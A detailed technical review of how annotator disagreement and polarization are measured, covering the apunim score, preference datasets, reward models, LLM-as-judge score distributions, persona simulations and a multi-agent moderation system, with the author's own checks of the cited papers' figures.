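The nDFU shows that an item's ratings have two peaks but not why, as its developers note on its software page. Pavlopoulos and Likas had earlier proposed a yes-or-no test in which a characteristic such as gender explains an item's polarization if the nDFU is above 0 for all annotators together and exactly 0 within every group. Real data rarely meet that condition. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos replace the test with a score called apunim, short for "aposteriori unimodality", which uses all the items in a dataset and is calculated in four steps.

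1. Keep the items whose nDFU is above a threshold and which members of at least two groups have rated.
2. For each item, divide the annotators at random into groups of the same sizes as the real ones. If 80 men and 20 women rated the item, form random groups of 80 and 20. Calculate the nDFU of these groups, repeat this with 100 random splits, and average over splits and items. The result is the expected polarization.
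3. Calculate the nDFU of the real group's ratings on each item and average over items. The result is the observed polarization.
4. Combine the two:

Apunim = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The random groups make the comparison fair. nDFU depends on the number of ratings, so comparing women with all annotators would mix the effect of gender with the effect of sample size. Comparing women with men would fail in the most interesting case, when women agree that a comment is toxic and men agree that it isn't. Both groups would then have a low nDFU, and the difference between them would be close to zero.

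*Usage Examples*, in the documentation for the apunim software, contains a case small enough to check by hand. Three members of group A and three of group B rate two comments. On the first comment, A's ratings are 1, 1 and 2 and B's are 5, 5 and 4. On the second, A's are 2, 2 and 3 and B's are 4, 5 and 5. Each group's ratings have a single peak on both comments, so the observed polarization is 0. There are 20 ways to pick three of the six annotators, and the average nDFU across them is 0.75 for the first comment and 0.55 for the second. The expected polarization is therefore 0.65, and apunim is −0.65 / 0.35, or −1.86. The software samples random splits instead of listing them all, and outputs −1.35 for A and −1.78 for B.

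This example settles a contradiction between the paper's formula and its interpretation of the scores. By the formula, a negative score means that members of a group are more united than a random group of the same size, and a positive score means that they are more divided. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos instead take a positive score as evidence that a group disagrees with the others, and a negative score as evidence that its members disagree among themselves. Apunim's *Module Documentation* also associates positive scores with polarization "due to group differences". Yet the software gives strongly negative scores to two groups that are united and opposed to each other, as the formula implies. Both scores are also below −1, which the paper gives as the minimum. This report uses the formula's meaning of the sign for the group results below.

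The method tests significance by calculating an apunim score for each random split. A Student's t-test then checks whether the real score differs from the random ones, with a correction to account for testing several groups at once. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos first tested whether apunim differed from zero, but it nearly always did. They also tried a permutation test, which counts how many random splits give a result as extreme as the real one, but found it too slow.

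In the printed algorithm, the test compares the real score with the average of the random scores. In an ordinary t-test of this kind, generating enough random splits would make almost any difference significant. The software's p-values for the example are 0.11 and 0.13, far too large for such a test, so the software probably compares the real score with the spread of the random scores. An exact calculation for the example gives a p-value of 0.03 before correction, because only 3 percent of random splits leave a chosen group with a single peak on both comments.

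### Group results in four datasets

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos applied apunim to four datasets. Two are named after their lead authors, Kumar and Sap. The other two, the DICES datasets, contain conversations with AI chatbots. For these, they analyzed only annotators' judgments of whether the conversations were racist.

| Dataset | Items | Ratings per item | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | 20,000, sampled from 106,035 | About 5 | Toxicity of comments |
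| Sap | About 600 | About 6 | Hate speech |
| DICES-350 | 350 | 123 | Racism in chatbot conversations |
| DICES-990 | 990 | About 73 | Racism in chatbot conversations |

The paper's main overview lists 72,103 and 43,050 "comments" for the two DICES datasets, but these are totals of ratings, and each is listed under the wrong dataset. The 43,050 ratings belong to the dataset with 350 items and 123 raters (350 × 123 = 43,050). The item counts above come from the paper's appendix.

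The next table shows a selection of the statistically significant scores.

| Dataset | More united than random groups | More divided than random groups |
|---|---|---|
| Sap | Black annotators (−0.30), women (−0.18) | White annotators (0.14), men (0.09) |
| DICES-350 | African American annotators (−0.04) | Asian annotators (0.07) |
| DICES-990 | High school education or less (−0.08), Generation X and older (−0.05) | Generation Z (0.06), men (0.03) |
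| Kumar | Religion not important (−0.08), has seen toxic content (−0.07) | Religion very important (0.05), parents (0.05), bachelor's degree (0.04) |

The table leaves out race in DICES-990 because the paper gives two different sets of figures for it. The main results list −0.13 for Latino annotators and −0.12 for White annotators, but the appendix lists −0.003 and −0.02, which are the DICES-350 values.

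Reading the sign correctly reverses two of the paper's main findings. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos conclude that very religious annotators agree with one another but disagree with everyone else, and that less educated annotators are more subjective. By the formula, very religious annotators are more divided among themselves than random groups are, and less educated annotators are usually more united. The finding that ethnicity has some of the largest effects on hate speech tasks still holds, because it depends on the size of the scores, not their sign.

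Apunim doesn't compare a group's ratings with those of other groups, so a negative score doesn't show that the group opposes anyone. Suppose ten women all rate a comment 1, while five men rate it 1 and five other men rate it 5. Half the men agree with every woman, but apunim is −0.56 for women and 1 for men. Two opposed camps would both have negative scores, as in the software example. In the Sap and Kumar datasets, one gender has a negative score and the other has a positive score, so those results look more like one united group and one divided group than like a conflict between men and women.

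### Polarization that no group explains

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also report "inherent polarization", which they define as polarization that no possible division of the annotators can explain. Taken literally, this can't exist, because grouping annotators by the rating they gave would always make every group unanimous. The method actually calculates the expected polarization from step 2. They treat a high value as a sign that the characteristic they are studying, such as gender, is not the main cause. But in the software example the groups account for the whole split, and the expected polarization is still 0.65, because a random half of a divided population is usually divided too.

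The polarization that remains within the real groups is a better guide, and it supports a weaker version of the claim. If the expected polarization is 0.5, an apunim of −0.04 means the observed polarization is 0.48. Even the strongest score in the table, −0.30, would leave 0.35. The characteristics in these datasets therefore seem to leave most of the polarization unexplained. The unexplained part could come from chance, unclear instructions or an unrecorded characteristic.

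Pooling all the items to deal with the shortage of ratings can hide real divisions. Suppose men rate one comment 1 and another 5, and women do the opposite. On each comment, both groups are unanimous and the nDFU for all annotators is 1. In the pooled data, half of each group's ratings are 1s and half are 5s, so each group looks as polarized as the whole population and gender seems to explain none of the polarization. Apunim avoids this by calculating the nDFU separately for each item and then averaging.

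### How many annotators are enough

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos tested how many ratings the method needs by drawing random samples of three or more ratings per item, repeating each draw 30 times, and measuring how much the observed polarization varied. The variation fell quickly at first but changed little beyond about 20 ratings, which is far more than the usual three to five.

The figure of 20 is a rough guide because only the DICES datasets regularly have that many ratings per item, and Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos describe most of their items as unpolarized. An average over thousands of items can also be stable but inaccurate if chance adds a false second peak to many of them.

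If each group needs about 20 ratings per item, a group that makes up a tenth of the annotators would reach that number only on items with about 200 ratings in total. With five ratings per item, only 8 percent of items would be rated by at least two members of such a group. A score near zero for a small group is therefore weak evidence that its members judge the items as others do. DICES-350 comes closest to giving every group about 20 ratings per item. Its published totals imply that 30 White, 29 African American, 26 Asian, 22 Latino and 16 multiracial annotators rated each conversation.

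### Minorities that a filter removes

The threshold in step 1 can exclude the minorities that apunim is supposed to find. Suppose a share p of annotators all choose one end of the scale and everyone else chooses the other. The rise to the second peak is p and the height of the main peak is 1 − p, so

nDFU = p / (1 − p)

An item passes a threshold t only if p is greater than t / (1 + t). The paper uses a threshold of 0.2, which excludes every item where the minority is at most one sixth of the annotators.

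| Threshold | Largest united minority that the filter removes |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 33% |

In DICES-350, if all 16 multiracial annotators called a conversation racist and the other 107 said it was not, the nDFU would be 0.15 and the conversation would be excluded. At least 21 of the 123 annotators must dissent for an item to be kept. One dissenter is enough among five annotators but not among six, and most comments in the Sap dataset have six ratings. These minimums apply only when everyone in the majority chooses the same rating. If 45 percent of annotators choose 1, 40 percent choose 2 and 15 percent choose 5, the main peak is lower and the nDFU is 0.33, so the item is kept.

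It isn't clear that the published results use a threshold of 0.2. The rating totals imply that 313 of the 350 items in DICES-350 were kept, which is hard to reconcile with most items in the dataset being unpolarized. According to Apunim's documentation, the software excludes items at or below 0.01, which would fit the totals better. The paper used version 1.0.1 of Apunim and the current release is 1.0.6, so the cutoff may have changed. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos say that researchers should always report the threshold because it can bias the results.

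### What annotators disagree about

Group characteristics explain only part of the disagreement, so other researchers have looked at the items. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the individual judgments in two preference datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compare each pair of answers and say whether the better one is slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rate the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, across about 12,000 pairs. A one-point difference between the two answers counts as a slight preference, and a larger difference counts as a significant one.

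A pair counts as "diverging" if annotators prefer different answers, unless all the preferences are slight. In MultiPref, 39 percent of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24 percent did. Ordinary noise could produce a figure as high as MultiPref's, so these shares alone don't show that annotators have different tastes. Suppose that everyone agrees on which answer is better but each annotator picks the wrong one 12 percent of the time, which is what the Bradley-Terry model predicts for a two-point difference in reward. Four annotators would then disagree on 40 percent of pairs. This calculation ignores ties and slight preferences.

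Zhang and colleagues therefore read samples of diverging pairs and classified the causes of disagreement. They developed ten categories from 100 pairs in each dataset, and three of them then labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check that they applied the categories consistently. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6. Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the percentages total more than 100.

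| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Limits of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
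| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In a typical disagreement about length, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer has 356 words while the other has 53. "Pretend you are a postgresql server" is an example of an unclear task. One answer describes the database program in the first person, and the other imitates its command line. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes, cause most disagreements.

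The table shows only how the two answers differ. Nobody asked the annotators for their reasons or checked whether the same person consistently preferred shorter answers. The sample also has no comparison group of pairs on which annotators agreed. Many of those pairs probably differ in length too, so length may matter less than its 38 or 44 percent suggests. With so few labeled pairs, each large percentage is uncertain by about ten points in either direction.

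### How reward models handle divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models can distinguish pairs of answers that divide people from pairs on which people agree. Ideally, a reward model gives two answers similar scores when annotators are divided about them. The researchers trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, on either the majority's choice for each pair or every annotator's choice. With both methods, the two answers' scores typically differed by as much on divided pairs as on pairs with high agreement.

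A second test measured how often a model rated a random divided pair as more divisive than a random high-agreement pair. Guessing would score 0.5. The standard models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and two larger existing reward models scored 0.40 and 0.49 on MultiPref. Including every annotator's choice in the training data therefore did not enable the models to identify divided pairs.

Models that predict a distribution of rewards did better. One type, which predicts an average and a variance for each answer, scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. It was as good as the standard models at predicting which answer people prefer. Another type predicts what share of annotators will give an answer each score from 1 to 5, then multiplies the shares for 1 and 5 to get a simple polarization index. It scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2, which still means ranking about one comparison in three incorrectly.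 For distributions A to D in the section on rating scales, the index is 0.25, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.09, so the two distributions with separate camps rank highest. But the index would be 0 if the two camps gave scores of 2 and 4.

AI judges have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues used a prompt from a popular benchmark to ask a language model to choose the better answer or declare a tie. On MultiPref, the model picked a winner in 74 percent of diverging pairs and 73 percent of high-agreement pairs.

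This affects which AI systems do well on benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues used their model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. For 21 of these prompts, people could reasonably disagree about whether an AI system should comply or refuse, and the benchmark's AI judge always preferred the answer that complied. Systems that asked the user to clarify an unclear request lost in five of six cases. A developer whose system refuses any request that some users would consider unsafe will get lower scores, even if many people support that policy.

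### Answers without a preference behind them

Calling these disagreements "individual preferences" assumes that annotators have preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many don't. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that small changes in wording can change the answers. They distinguish four kinds of response:

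- a non-attitude, given without any underlying preference;
- a constructed preference, made up on the spot from whatever seems important at the time;
- a measurement artifact, which comes from confusion or inattention;
- a genuine preference.

Some annotators in PRISM rated very similar items more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the same person's scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In 44 of those 136 pairs, the person had rated the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

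Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are, because every case was selected for being inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also did the coding themselves and used the content of the item as one criterion. They reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes. But PRISM participants score several models' answers side by side, so a greeting may get a low score because the other answers were better.

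The same data are little evidence that these problems are common in judgments about values. Of the 44 cases, 25 are non-attitudes about generic or factual content. Only four cases involve values. None of these four is a non-attitude, and three are constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model.

In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that ask for essentially the same thing in different words. Up to 100 annotators rated both prompts in a pair, which gave 281 pairs of ratings. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71 percent of these pairs and more than 30 points apart in 17 percent. One annotator rated one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and another 0.

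The paper also reports a higher rate of inconsistency, 36 percent of all 673 pairs of ratings in PluriHarms. But that figure includes ratings of four pairs of prompts that differ in how harmful they are, according to the researchers' own analysis. A person who rates the more harmful prompt 20 points higher is being consistent but still counts toward the 36 percent. The three equivalent pairs are a better measure, and their results suggest that most people's judgments of harm stay about the same when a prompt is reworded.

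### When removing noise removes a viewpoint

Ghafouri and colleagues also measured the effect of removing the least consistent annotators. In PluriHarms, this changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. On average, the more consistent half of the annotators rate prompts 13 points higher for harm than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the overall judgment more permissive, so it isn't random noise.

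Response style could produce the same pattern. Annotators who rate nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 will always look consistent because their ratings have little room to vary, while those who use the whole scale will look less consistent even if they rate carefully. If many annotators rate most prompts near the top, a filter for consistency will favor people who consider almost everything harmful. The 18.6 percent may therefore partly reflect the loss of a viewpoint, or of a way of using the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explain almost none of the differences in consistency, but this does not rule out response style. They also say that nobody yet knows whether filtering for consistency improves reward models.

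Whether a developer filters for consistency or for polarization, a numerical cutoff meant to remove noise may therefore also remove people who see an item differently. Comparing the average rating before and after filtering would reveal a shift like the 13 points in PluriHarms, but not whether the people removed had stable views.

### Several acceptable answers

The opposite view is that disagreement often reflects several valid perspectives. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Malaysia, which has several large ethnic, religious and linguistic groups. One of its examples is when Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

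Chua and colleagues had 20 participants judge AI answers to 107 prompts based on Malaysian online discussions. Each prompt had three answers and three judges, who marked each answer as acceptable or not and briefly explained why. For 85 prompts (79 percent), at least two answers were acceptable to a majority of the judges. The researchers call the additional answers "hidden consensus" because a method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard them.

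That figure is almost exactly what chance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65 percent. If every judge accepted answers independently at random with that probability, a majority would accept a given answer 72 percent of the time, and 80 percent of prompts would have at least two such answers. Each person would also accept more than one answer 72 percent of the time, close to the actual 70 percent. If only answers accepted by all three judges are counted, 18 percent of prompts would have at least two by chance, compared with the actual 21 percent. With 107 prompts, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

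Chua and colleagues checked whether some participants had accepted everything. They found that participants who accepted more answers were no less likely to agree with the majority, and that between 71 and 100 percent of each person's choices had majority support. But independent judges would also agree about 88 percent of the time with a majority vote that includes their own, so this check can't rule out indiscriminate acceptance either.

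The match with chance doesn't prove that people answered at random, and their written explanations suggest they had reasons. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, all three judges accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principles against career obligations. But the study includes only a few such examples, and they show people accepting more than one answer rather than disagreeing. If this is common, some of the apparent division in two-way choices comes from people who would have accepted either answer.

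Another of the paper's findings depends on how the researchers broke ties. When only the most popular answer to each prompt counts, the first of three answers wins on 57 prompts, the second on 36 and the third on 14, but the second has the most acceptances overall. Chua and colleagues see this as a distortion caused by picking a single winner. However, 44 prompts have a tie for most popular answer, more than twice the 21-prompt gap between the first and second answers, so a different rule for ties could reverse their order.

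### Values, taste or no preference

How much disagreement reflects conflicting values depends heavily on the prompts. None of the disagreements in HelpSteer2's labeled sample were about safety. Safety was a factor in 16 percent of disagreements in MultiPref, which takes some of its prompts from a dataset about harmful requests. Chua and colleagues chose topics on which background might matter. For everyday requests, the evidence suggests that most disagreement comes from style and unclear tasks. For hate speech and harm, the differences between ethnic groups and the stability of most repeated judgments suggest that many people hold real and different views. The evidence that people lack preferences is strongest for greetings and simple facts, where a lack of preference matters least.

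The cause of a disagreement also affects whether an average is useful. If half of users want 50 words and half want 350, an answer of 200 words may be acceptable to both, though a length setting would serve them better. If a request is unclear, the system can ask what the user meant. But there may be no acceptable middle between complying with a dangerous request and refusing it, and a developer has to decide whose judgment takes priority.

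## Measurements of AI models: what a spread of answers means

When 100 people rate an AI answer, a wide spread of ratings shows that the people differ, though noise and response style can also widen it. When one model rates the same answer 100 times, the spread depends on how uncertain the model is, on the wording of the prompt, and on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. Any index for rating scales can be computed from both sets of ratings, but for the model it measures randomness within a single rater rather than differences between raters.

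### How temperature changes an index

A language model writes one token at a time (a word, part of a word or a number) and gives every possible next token a probability. If pᵢ is the probability of rating i at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Temperatures below 1 make already likely ratings more likely, and temperatures above 1 make the probabilities of the ratings more equal. At 0, the model always gives its most likely rating.

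Suppose that at temperature 1 a model rates an answer 1 with probability 9/16, 5 with probability 4/16, and 2, 3 or 4 with probability 1/16 each.

| Temperature | Probability of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (percent) | Entropy (bits) | Variance | nDFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.5, 12.5, 12.5, 12.5, 25 | 2.16 | 2.69 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 56.25, 6.25, 6.25, 6.25, 25 | 1.72 | 2.98 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 81, 1, 1, 1, 16 | 0.87 | 2.21 | 0.19 |
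| 0 | 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model, the prompt and the answer are the same in every row. Lowering the temperature from 2 to 0.5 cuts the entropy by more than half. Lowering it from 2 to 1 reduces the entropy but raises the variance and leaves the nDFU unchanged. The probability of a 5 is 25 percent at both settings, but half of the probability in the middle moves to a 1.

More samples give a more precise estimate of the model's probabilities, but they don't add raters. Fresh samples from one model with one prompt all come from a single rater, so they have no persistent disagreement in Saravanan and colleagues' sense, even if the model picks each of two answers half the time.

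Prompt wording and training also affect the spread of a model's answers. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, attribute unstable model output to both random sampling and sensitivity to prompt wording. *Investigating LLM Probability Concentration via Branching Factor (BF)* estimates how many plausible next steps a model has while writing, and finds that alignment tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions and human preferences, sharply concentrates its probabilities. A narrow histogram may therefore result from that training, and is not evidence that people agree.

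### Two-peaked judgments from AI judges

Developers often use a language model to judge other models' answers. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) read the judge's probability for each possible score, at temperature 1, instead of sampling scores. This removes sampling error but not the dependence on temperature.

The multimodality of a distribution measures how far it is from having a single peak. It is the least probability one would have to add to fill the gaps between peaks, divided by the new total. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, one would add 0.1 to the middle, so the multimodality is 0.1 / 1.1, or 0.09. The nDFU of the same distribution is 0.2. Unlike the nDFU, multimodality grows with the distance between peaks, because a wider gap takes more probability to fill. On a five-point scale, two equal camps score 0.60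 if they are at 1 and 5, and 0.33 if they are at 2 and 4.

The next table shows average multimodality on MT-Bench, a set of questions with answers from several models. The judges either explained their reasoning briefly before deciding or decided immediately.

| Judge and task | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, scores from 1 to 9 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| GPT-4o, scores from 1 to 99 | 0.357 | 0.440 |
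| GPT-4o, five-point comparison of two answers | 0.021 | 0.041 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scores from 1 to 9 | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scores from 1 to 99 | 0.382 | 0.365 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, five-point comparison of two answers | 0.107 | 0.245 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the jump in multimodality between the 9-point and 99-point scales largely to a preference for certain number tokens, though it could be mistaken for separate opinions that the coarser scale hid. With reasoning, GPT-4o gives a multiple of five an average probability of 0.036 and a number next to one only 0.002. The 19 multiples of five between 1 and 99 therefore hold about 68 percent of the probability. The researchers don't calculate what share of the multimodality this preference causes, but an example shows that it could be nearly all. If a judge gives probabilities of 10 percent to 80, 80 percent to 85 and 10 percent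 to 90, it has one opinion, rounded to the nearest five, but its multimodality is 0.44. Regrouping the scale into steps of five lowers this to 0.

Part of the difference also comes from the measure itself. When two equal camps sit at opposite ends of a K-point scale, the measure equals (K − 2)/K, which is 0.78 for nine points and 0.98 for 99. Scores from scales of different lengths are therefore not comparable, even if the judge has no bias toward particular numbers.

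Reasoning lowered multimodality in 15 of the 16 combinations of judge, task and dataset that the paper reports. It also narrowed the spread of scores. When GPT-4o scored answers from RewardBench, another benchmark, on a scale of 1 to 9, the average standard deviation fell from 10 to 4 percent of the scale's length. Wang and colleagues explain that the judge commits to one line of reasoning and then bases its score on that text.

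Each distribution in the experiment comes after a single piece of reasoning, so this result doesn't mean that reasoning makes the judge certain. Suppose half of a judge's possible explanations lead to a firm score of 2 and half to a firm score of 8. The variance is 0 after any one explanation but 9 across all of them. To find out how uncertain a reasoning model is, a researcher needs to sample the reasoning repeatedly as well as the score.

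### Whether an uncertain model points to divided people

A model's spread could still be useful if it were widest on the items that divide people. Wang and colleagues tested this on 961 comparisons in MT-Bench that had more than one human judgment. The rank correlation between the spread of the model's judgments and the spread of human judgments was 0.19 to 0.27 for GPT-4o. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.14 to 0.24 when the model scored answers and close to 0 when it chose between them.

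Across 1,000 responses in HelpSteer2, the correlation between GPT-4o's uncertainty and annotators' disagreement depended on what they were rating. It was 0.36 for correctness, 0.32 for coherence and 0.24 for helpfulness, but about 0 for complexity and verbosity. Length and detail were the most common cause of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' sample from the same dataset, so the model's uncertainty may be least informative where differences in taste matter most. The spread is still useful for assessing quality, since the average of a judge's score distribution identified the better answer more accurately than its most likely score in 92 of 120 tests.

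Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B, to state a probability for each category a text might belong to. The stated probabilities are themselves one sampled answer, and they may not match the probabilities the model would use to choose a category. The texts came from two datasets. One, BABE, has 3,575 news sentences, which five experts each classified as factual, mixed or opinion. The other has 2,974 social media comments, each with one to five judgments of whether it is hate speech.

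To see whether concentrated probabilities go with human agreement, Wang and Li calculated

Concentration = 1 − entropy / log K

for each text, where K is the number of categories and the entropy uses the same logarithm. They grouped texts by concentration and measured human agreement in each group with Krippendorff's alpha.

| Model | News sentences | Hate speech | Comments on which one category gets at least 95 percent |
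|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Agreement rises with concentration | Irregular, but highest in the top group | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Agreement rises with concentration | Irregular, but highest in the top group | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Weaker and uneven | Irregular, but highest in the top group | 52% |

The last column covers the same comments for all three models. If a text counted as settled once a model was 95 percent sure, nearly nine in ten comments would be settled with Luna and one in sixteen with Sonnet 5. A model's level of stated confidence resembles a response style, so only comparisons within one model are informative. Alpha also has a drawback in this test, because it corrects for the disagreement expected by chance within each group. When nearly all labels in a group are the same, alpha can be low even if annotators rarely disagree.

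A second test avoids that problem. Among sentences that a model labeled factual, a higher stated probability generally went with a larger share of experts choosing "factual". The same was true for opinion, but there was no such trend for sentences labeled mixed. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the models' probabilities across all labels were also closer to the human votes than their single most likely labels were. That is weaker evidence, since any model that is often wrong can get closer to the votes by spreading its probability across labels.

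### Models that imitate a population

Some researchers want a model to reproduce the variety of a population as well as show where people disagree. They often give it personas, short descriptions of the people it should imitate. In *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation*, da Silva, Minetto and colleagues (2026) built personas from combinations of gender, economic status, political orientation and personality, and had several agents per persona judge pictures of city scenes. The agents behaved consistently but varied little.

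Limited variation within groups can hide or exaggerate division. Suppose 70 percent of one group supports a rule and 30 percent of an equally large second group does. If every simulated person gives their own group's most common answer, the overall vote is still 50:50, and fractionalization is still 0.5. But the gap between the groups grows from 40 points to 100, and disagreement within them disappears. A study that reports only the overall split would miss this error. If the real shares are 70 and 60 percent, the simulated vote is unanimous, and the 35 percent who oppose the rule disappear.

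A simulation can also reproduce the amount of human disagreement but not where it occurs. In *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026) studied judgments of whether one sentence follows from another. Groups of different models produced label distributions similar to people's, but with idiosyncratic judgments and patterns of disagreement. The models' explanations were longer than people's but less varied in style.

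Adjusting a model's outputs can correct the overall spread of its answers more easily than it can correct which items have the most spread. With two options, changing the temperature multiplies the log-odds of every item by the same factor, so the order of items from most to least divided stays the same. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models struggle to reproduce human disagreement about emotions without further training on labeled examples, although a light recalibration of their outputs improved the match. A useful test of a recalibration is whether it also improves the ranking of items by how much they divide people.

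Whether reasoning helps a model capture human disagreement depends on how the model learned to reason. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) found across 60 set-ups and three tasks that reasoning trained on problems with checkable answers made models worse at this, possibly because such training rewards finding one correct result. Simple step-by-step prompting helped models trained on human feedback. That improvement need not contradict the narrowing that Wang and colleagues observed, because their judges gave their own verdicts, while a model predicting how people vary can use its reasoning to list the views people might hold.

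A study's design can also produce a match in spread. Donkers and Ziegler (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Differ in Processing Uncertainty in Polarized Discourse*, paired 122 people with "mirror personas" that copied each person's rating tendencies, and had both rate the same AI-generated posts about a universal basic income. People and models both reliably distinguished polarized discussions from moderate ones. Copying the tendencies allows direct comparison, but a similar spread of ratings would then not be evidence that the model had predicted human variety by itself.

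To judge whether a simulation understates division, readers need to know which population it is meant to represent. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, in *Whose Personae?*, reviewed 63 persona studies from 2023 to 2025 and found that many did not clearly specify the task or the population.

Comparing models with subgroups of real annotators is a more direct approach. *LLM depolarization via aposteriori unimodality* (Giannoutsos, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) uses polarization to filter out insubstantial disagreements, then compares models with human subgroups using ordinary agreement statistics. Both steps can hide the views of small minorities, as the previous section explained. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, who describe the method in their own paper, also suggest testing whether AI judges reproduce the polarization of minority groups. Judges that did so could make up for the shortage of annotators.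 But the models would first have to match those groups on items that many group members had rated, so some large human samples would still be necessary.

### Disagreement among agents as a warning

AI agents could help moderators find contested content even if they do not imitate anyone accurately. *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans* (Wawer and Chudziak, ICLR 2026 workshop) describes a system of five agents that all run on one model, DeepSeek-V3. Each agent's prompt emphasizes one concern: context, community norms, free expression, legal standards or preventing harm. The agents explain their reasoning and vote to keep or remove a comment. A second model turns the explanations into lists of numbers, and the system measures how similar these lists are.

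Wawer and Chudziak expected people to be most divided when the agents reasoned alike but voted differently. They tested this on 600 comments from the hate speech collection that Wang and Li used, with equal numbers of comments at low, medium and high levels of human disagreement.

| Agents' reasoning | Agents' votes | Comments | Average human disagreement (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Split | 85 | 0.81 |
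| Different | Split | 361 | 0.76 |
| Similar | Same | 23 | 0.67 |
| Different | Same | 131 | 0.36 |

Human disagreement was higher when the agents' votes split, but the difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant. The four predicted levels formed only two groups, one with split votes and one without.

The system sends a comment to a human reviewer whenever the votes split. Its F1 score was 0.55. F1 combines recall, the share of contested comments the system finds, with precision, the share of its warnings that are correct. Using raw divergence between the agents gave an F1 of 0.50 and a recall of 0.915. The system doesn't use similarity of reasoning to decide which comments to send to a reviewer, so that similarity can't explain the improvement.

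The gain is also modest compared with using no system and sending every comment to a reviewer. If "contested" means the 200 comments with the most human disagreement, reviewing everything would have a recall of 1 and a precision of one third, which gives an F1 of 0.50, the same as raw divergence. The five-agent system does somewhat better. It sends 446 comments to reviewers, and judging from its F1, about 178 of them are contested, compared with 149 if it had picked 446 at random. It would spare reviewers 154 comments but miss about 22 contested ones.

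The agents split their votes on 74 percent of the comments, but much of this disagreement comes from the prompts, because the researchers told one agent to defend free expression and another to prevent harm. The figure therefore does not measure how divided people are. Wawer and Chudziak propose using different underlying models in future, partly to separate differences in reasoning from differences in vocabulary.

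### Equal ratings from different representations

Attempts to compare reasoning as well as votes address a limit of every index based on ratings. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways agents can disagree. Divergence is a difference in judgment, such as when two people assign different probabilities to the same claim. Representational misalignment is a difference in how they picture the thing they are judging. Representational misalignment is separate from the conflict of goals that Kierans and colleagues' misalignment score measures.

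Their example is early astronomy. Galileo and Pope Urban VIII disagreed about whether the sun was the center of the universe, but early sun-centered and earth-centered models made similar predictions about where planets would appear in the sky. Supporters of the two models would give nearly the same probability of an eclipse on a certain date. Every polarization index would therefore be close to 0, even though the two sides had incompatible pictures of the solar system.

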